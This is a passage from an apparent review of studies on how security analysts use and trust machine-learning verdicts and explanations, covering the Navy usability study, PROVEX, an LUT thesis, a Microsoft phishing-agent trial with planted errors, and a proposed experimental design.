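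Participants also wanted explanations to support the next step, such as by naming the addresses to block. They worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack, and one of the two analysts suggested warning users that the machine can be wrong. Mink and colleagues don't generalize from their sample. The interviews are a good source of hypotheses to test, but they can't show how often wrong explanations mislead analysts.

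For their 2023 survey, Bhusal and colleagues showed real explanations to four experts: one for system logs, one for malicious PDF files and two for manipulated images. The experts rated the explanations' coherence with expert knowledge as medium for PDF files and low for the other two tasks. They rated actionability, meaning how well an explanation guides a decision, as low to medium for PDF files and low for the others. The log expert was surprised that about half the explanation methods gave the most weight to a message about receiving a block of data, and wanted to know how certain each method's ranking was.

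The malware expert would use only methods that ranked the average position of images as the most important feature, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The expert was judging plausibility, and following this preference would mean rejecting Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and GradientSHAP. Both were at least as faithful as DeepLIFT, with average faithfulness correlations of 0.668 and 0.746, compared with 0.667 for DeepLIFT.

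### Six Navy analysts and two tools

Analysts can also like a tool that they use badly. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts use two tools during simulated attacks, for 75 minutes per tool. One was a commercial malware detector that scored files from 1 to 10. The other, Situ, scored network traffic by how unusual it was.

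| | Malware detector | Situ |
|---|---|---|
| Usability score (68 is average) | 56.7 | 65.4 |
| Share of an analyst's conclusions that were false, on average | 28% | 57% |
| Comments on whether they would use it at work (1 means all positive) | 0.83 | 1 |

More than half of the conclusions analysts drew with Situ were false, meaning that they mistook harmless activity for an attack. Yet every comment about using Situ at work was positive. The study had no group working without the tools, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped or hurt.

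Only one analyst claimed to understand how Situ calculated its scores, although the researchers had explained this beforehand. That analyst had the lowest share of false conclusions with Situ (43%) but the highest with the malware detector (67%). Another analyst distrusted the malware detector because it reported 100% confidence for every file. Oesch and colleagues attribute this distrust to an unclear mental model, but it seems reasonable, since a confidence score that is the same for every file gives no information about any particular one.

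The paper also reports no correlation between experience and performance, but six people are too few to rule one out. In its data, the correlation between years of experience and correct conclusions with the malware detector is about 0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to 0.94.

### PROVEX: tested on the model, but not on analysts

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) evaluated faithfulness and usefulness separately. It explains alerts from KAIROS, a detector that looks for unusual events in a computer's activity logs. On one recorded attack, its explanations had a comprehensiveness of 0.82, where higher is better, and a sufficiency of 0.15, where lower is better. Both are good results. (The paper's sample output uses the opposite scale for sufficiency.) Removing the top-ranked event, in which a web server started a command shell, lowered the anomaly score by 78% and canceled the alert.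 Removing either of two low-ranked events lowered the score by 3% at most. The paper did not compare its explainers with a random choice of events, but these results are still decent evidence of faithfulness for that attack.

The evidence of usefulness is much weaker, consisting of the authors' own analysis and feedback from unnamed peers. The authors acknowledge that they did no formal study with professional analysts. They also didn't measure analysts' trust, although enhancing it is an aim stated in the paper's full title.

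PROVEX also explained some false alarms, in which KAIROS had flagged rare but harmless maintenance work. Dhanuka and Rastogi suggest that a faithful explanation could help an analyst notice such a mistake. The explanation could also make the false alarm more convincing. To find out which happens, researchers would need to show analysts wrong verdicts.

### The LUT experiment

Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, asked whether people can tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. Eight participants judged 100 examples of hate-speech classification under four conditions:

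- the verdict of BERT, a language model used here as a classifier, without an explanation
- an explanation written by GPT on its own
- a GPT explanation written with knowledge of BERT's verdict
- a GPT explanation that also drew on SHAP attributions

Participants rated the explanations' plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness on five-point scales, for a total of 9,600 ratings. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with the thesis's measure of faithfulness (all correlations were below 0.03).

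However, Aziz defined true faithfulness by the words that people had marked as reasons in one of the datasets. Those words are effectively an expert reference, so agreement with them measures plausibility. The near-zero correlations therefore don't show that participants failed to recognize explanations that misdescribed BERT. To test that, Aziz would have had to compare the ratings with deletion tests or similar checks on BERT.

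The trust ratings are more informative. Trust when the verdict was wrong was 96–98% of its level when the verdict was right, so if right verdicts averaged a rating of 4, wrong ones would average about 3.9. Participants also rated all three kinds of GPT explanation well above the verdict alone.

The correlation can't be carried over to security analysts, because it doesn't measure faithfulness to the model even for hate speech. The pattern of misplaced trust might carry over, but eight people judging hate speech can't establish that. Security analysts can check an explanation against logs or files, while the label of a borderline hateful post partly depends on opinion. But an analyst with hundreds of alerts may not have time to check.

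### Analyst studies from 2025 and 2026

The Navy study and the interviews by Mink and colleagues predate the widespread use of language models in security operations. Newer studies mostly examine assistants built on these models.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify simulated alerts accompanied by four styles of explanation. Each person judged four alerts per style.

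| Explanation style | Correct decisions | Trust score (0–100) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 54.2 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 62.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 71.4 | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 77.9 | 49.6 |

The style of explanation mattered, but every condition included some explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none. Rajhans calls the third column "trust calibration". Well-calibrated trust is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, but the results don't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so a higher score may only mean more trust. Rajhans also reports that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

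The assistant in *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) selects evidence about an alert and shows SHAP values for and against each type of attack, but gives no verdict for people to copy. With the selected evidence, 13 participants classified alerts 21% more accurately and 24% faster than with all the features. They may have done better simply because they had less to read. None was a professional analyst, which also limits the result. In the malware game, novices opened much the same evidence as experts but made more mistakes.

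For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two researchers spent 14 months working as analysts in a university's security operations center and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. Other analysts used it during the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output in their closing reports. Banstola and colleagues think the analysts reused the output mainly because it was easy to verify. For example, the assistant supplied screenshots of the services it had consulted.

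Reuse is better evidence of trust than questionnaire answers, because the analysts were responsible for the reports. But the study did not measure whether they closed the tickets correctly, and the researchers considered controlled experiments infeasible in that setting. The screenshots help an analyst check whether a statement is supported by evidence, but they don't show what led the assistant to its conclusion.

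### Higher agreement, same accuracy

Suppose two groups of analysts review the same 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right. One group sees only the verdicts, and the other also sees explanations.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Agreement with the model | 82% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 82% |

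The explanations persuade analysts to accept four more right verdicts and four more wrong ones. Agreement rises by eight points, but accuracy stays the same. If $p$ is the share of right verdicts, and $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_W$ are the changes in how often analysts accept right and wrong ones, then

$$\Delta_{\text{agreement}} = p\,\Delta_R + (1-p)\,\Delta_W, \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = p\,\Delta_R - (1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

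Here $\Delta_R$ is 5 points and $\Delta_W$ is 20. The same changes in behavior would raise accuracy by almost four points with a model that is right 95% of the time, but lower it by five points with a model that is right 60% of the time. A study should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong verdicts separately, because its overall accuracy depends on how many wrong verdicts the researcher included.

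### Planting wrong verdicts

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's own phishing agent with 167 professional analysts, who each classified 25 emails. Bono randomly assigned 56 analysts to see the agent's verdicts, with its explanations in a separate file, 52 to work without AI, and 59 to receive the emails in the agent's order of priority but without its verdicts.

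The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works at Microsoft, planted two mistakes in each analyst's queue, one of each kind. Bono reversed the verdict on a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 and attached the explanation for a harmless Microsoft 365 email, making sure that no detail obviously conflicted with the phishing email.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Analysts without AI who gave the same answer |
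|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", right | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", right | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts with the agent missed 46% of the planted phishing emails, compared with 17% for analysts without it. This is much better evidence of misplaced trust among security analysts than the LUT experiment.

For "not malicious" verdicts, the agent raised agreement by 21 points when it was right and by 29 points when it was wrong. Accuracy improves if more than 58% of such verdicts are right, by the formula above, and 19 of every 20 were. At that rate, though, the extra missed phishing emails would outweigh the avoided false alarms if one miss did more than about 14 times as much harm as one false alarm, which is quite possible if a single email can lead to a break-in.

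Bono concludes that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts without question, but the evidence is limited. The six-point difference on planted false alarms has a 95% interval of roughly −13 to 25 points. Bono also sees little benefit in having analysts review "not malicious" verdicts, because they tend to agree with them. Yet analysts caught 54% of the planted misses even when shown the misleading verdict, and analysts without AI caught 83%. Reviewing a sample of these emails with the verdict hidden would probably be more useful than reviewing none.

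The trial does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because no group received verdicts without explanations and an analyst could read a verdict without opening the file that explained it.

### A stronger design

A better study would add a group that sees only verdicts and would vary how faithful the explanations are. It could use the toy detector, which correctly flags invoice_viewer.exe but also wrongly flags a harmless debugger that is unsigned, packed, built with linker version 2.25 and able to inject code into other processes.

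| Explanation | invoice_viewer.exe | Harmless debugger |
|---|---|---|
| None | verdict only | verdict only |
| Faithful | linker version, packed code | linker version, packed code |
| Mostly unfaithful, but true of the file | code injection, start at login | code injection |
| Deliberately wrong | records keystrokes | records keystrokes |

The study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose cases with known answers and test every explanation against the model before using it.
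2. Include right and wrong verdicts of both kinds, malicious and benign.
3. Rotate the explanations among analysts, so that each analyst sees a file only once but every file appears with every type of explanation.
4. Ask for a decision before showing the verdict and again afterwards, and record the time taken and any checks the analyst makes.
5. Ask for ratings of plausibility and trust only after the second decision.
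6. Ask how the model would respond to a change, such as rebuilding the program with another linker.

The last question tests whether an analyst has learned anything about the model. The model would classify both programs as benign if they had been built with another linker. An analyst who saw the faithful explanation has a good chance of predicting this, while one who saw the code-injection explanation would probably expect the same verdict as before.

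An unfaithful explanation such as "code injection" may persuade analysts to accept the detector's verdict whether it is right or wrong, while a faithful one such as "linker version" may make them doubt it in both cases. The faithful explanation could then lower their accuracy on real malware, even though it correctly shows that the detector is unsound. If a study included only right verdicts, the unfaithful explanation would look better. The deliberately wrong explanation is used separately to test whether analysts check statements against the file.

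Such a study needs enough wrong verdicts. If each analyst judged one, the study would need about 93 analysts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong verdicts from 50% to 70%. If each judged five, about 26 per group could be enough, provided that one analyst's judgments are only weakly correlated with each other. But if too many verdicts are wrong, analysts will notice that the model is unreliable and become more careful than they would be at work.

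Recruitment is difficult but possible. Mink and colleagues needed nearly a year to find 18 practitioners, while Bono's study included 167 analysts and paid $35 to $85 for good-faith participation. Studies should use recorded cases, since a planted false explanation on a live alert could cause someone to miss a real attack. Researchers should also tell participants afterwards which explanations were false, because some practitioners expect to learn from explanations what attacks look like.
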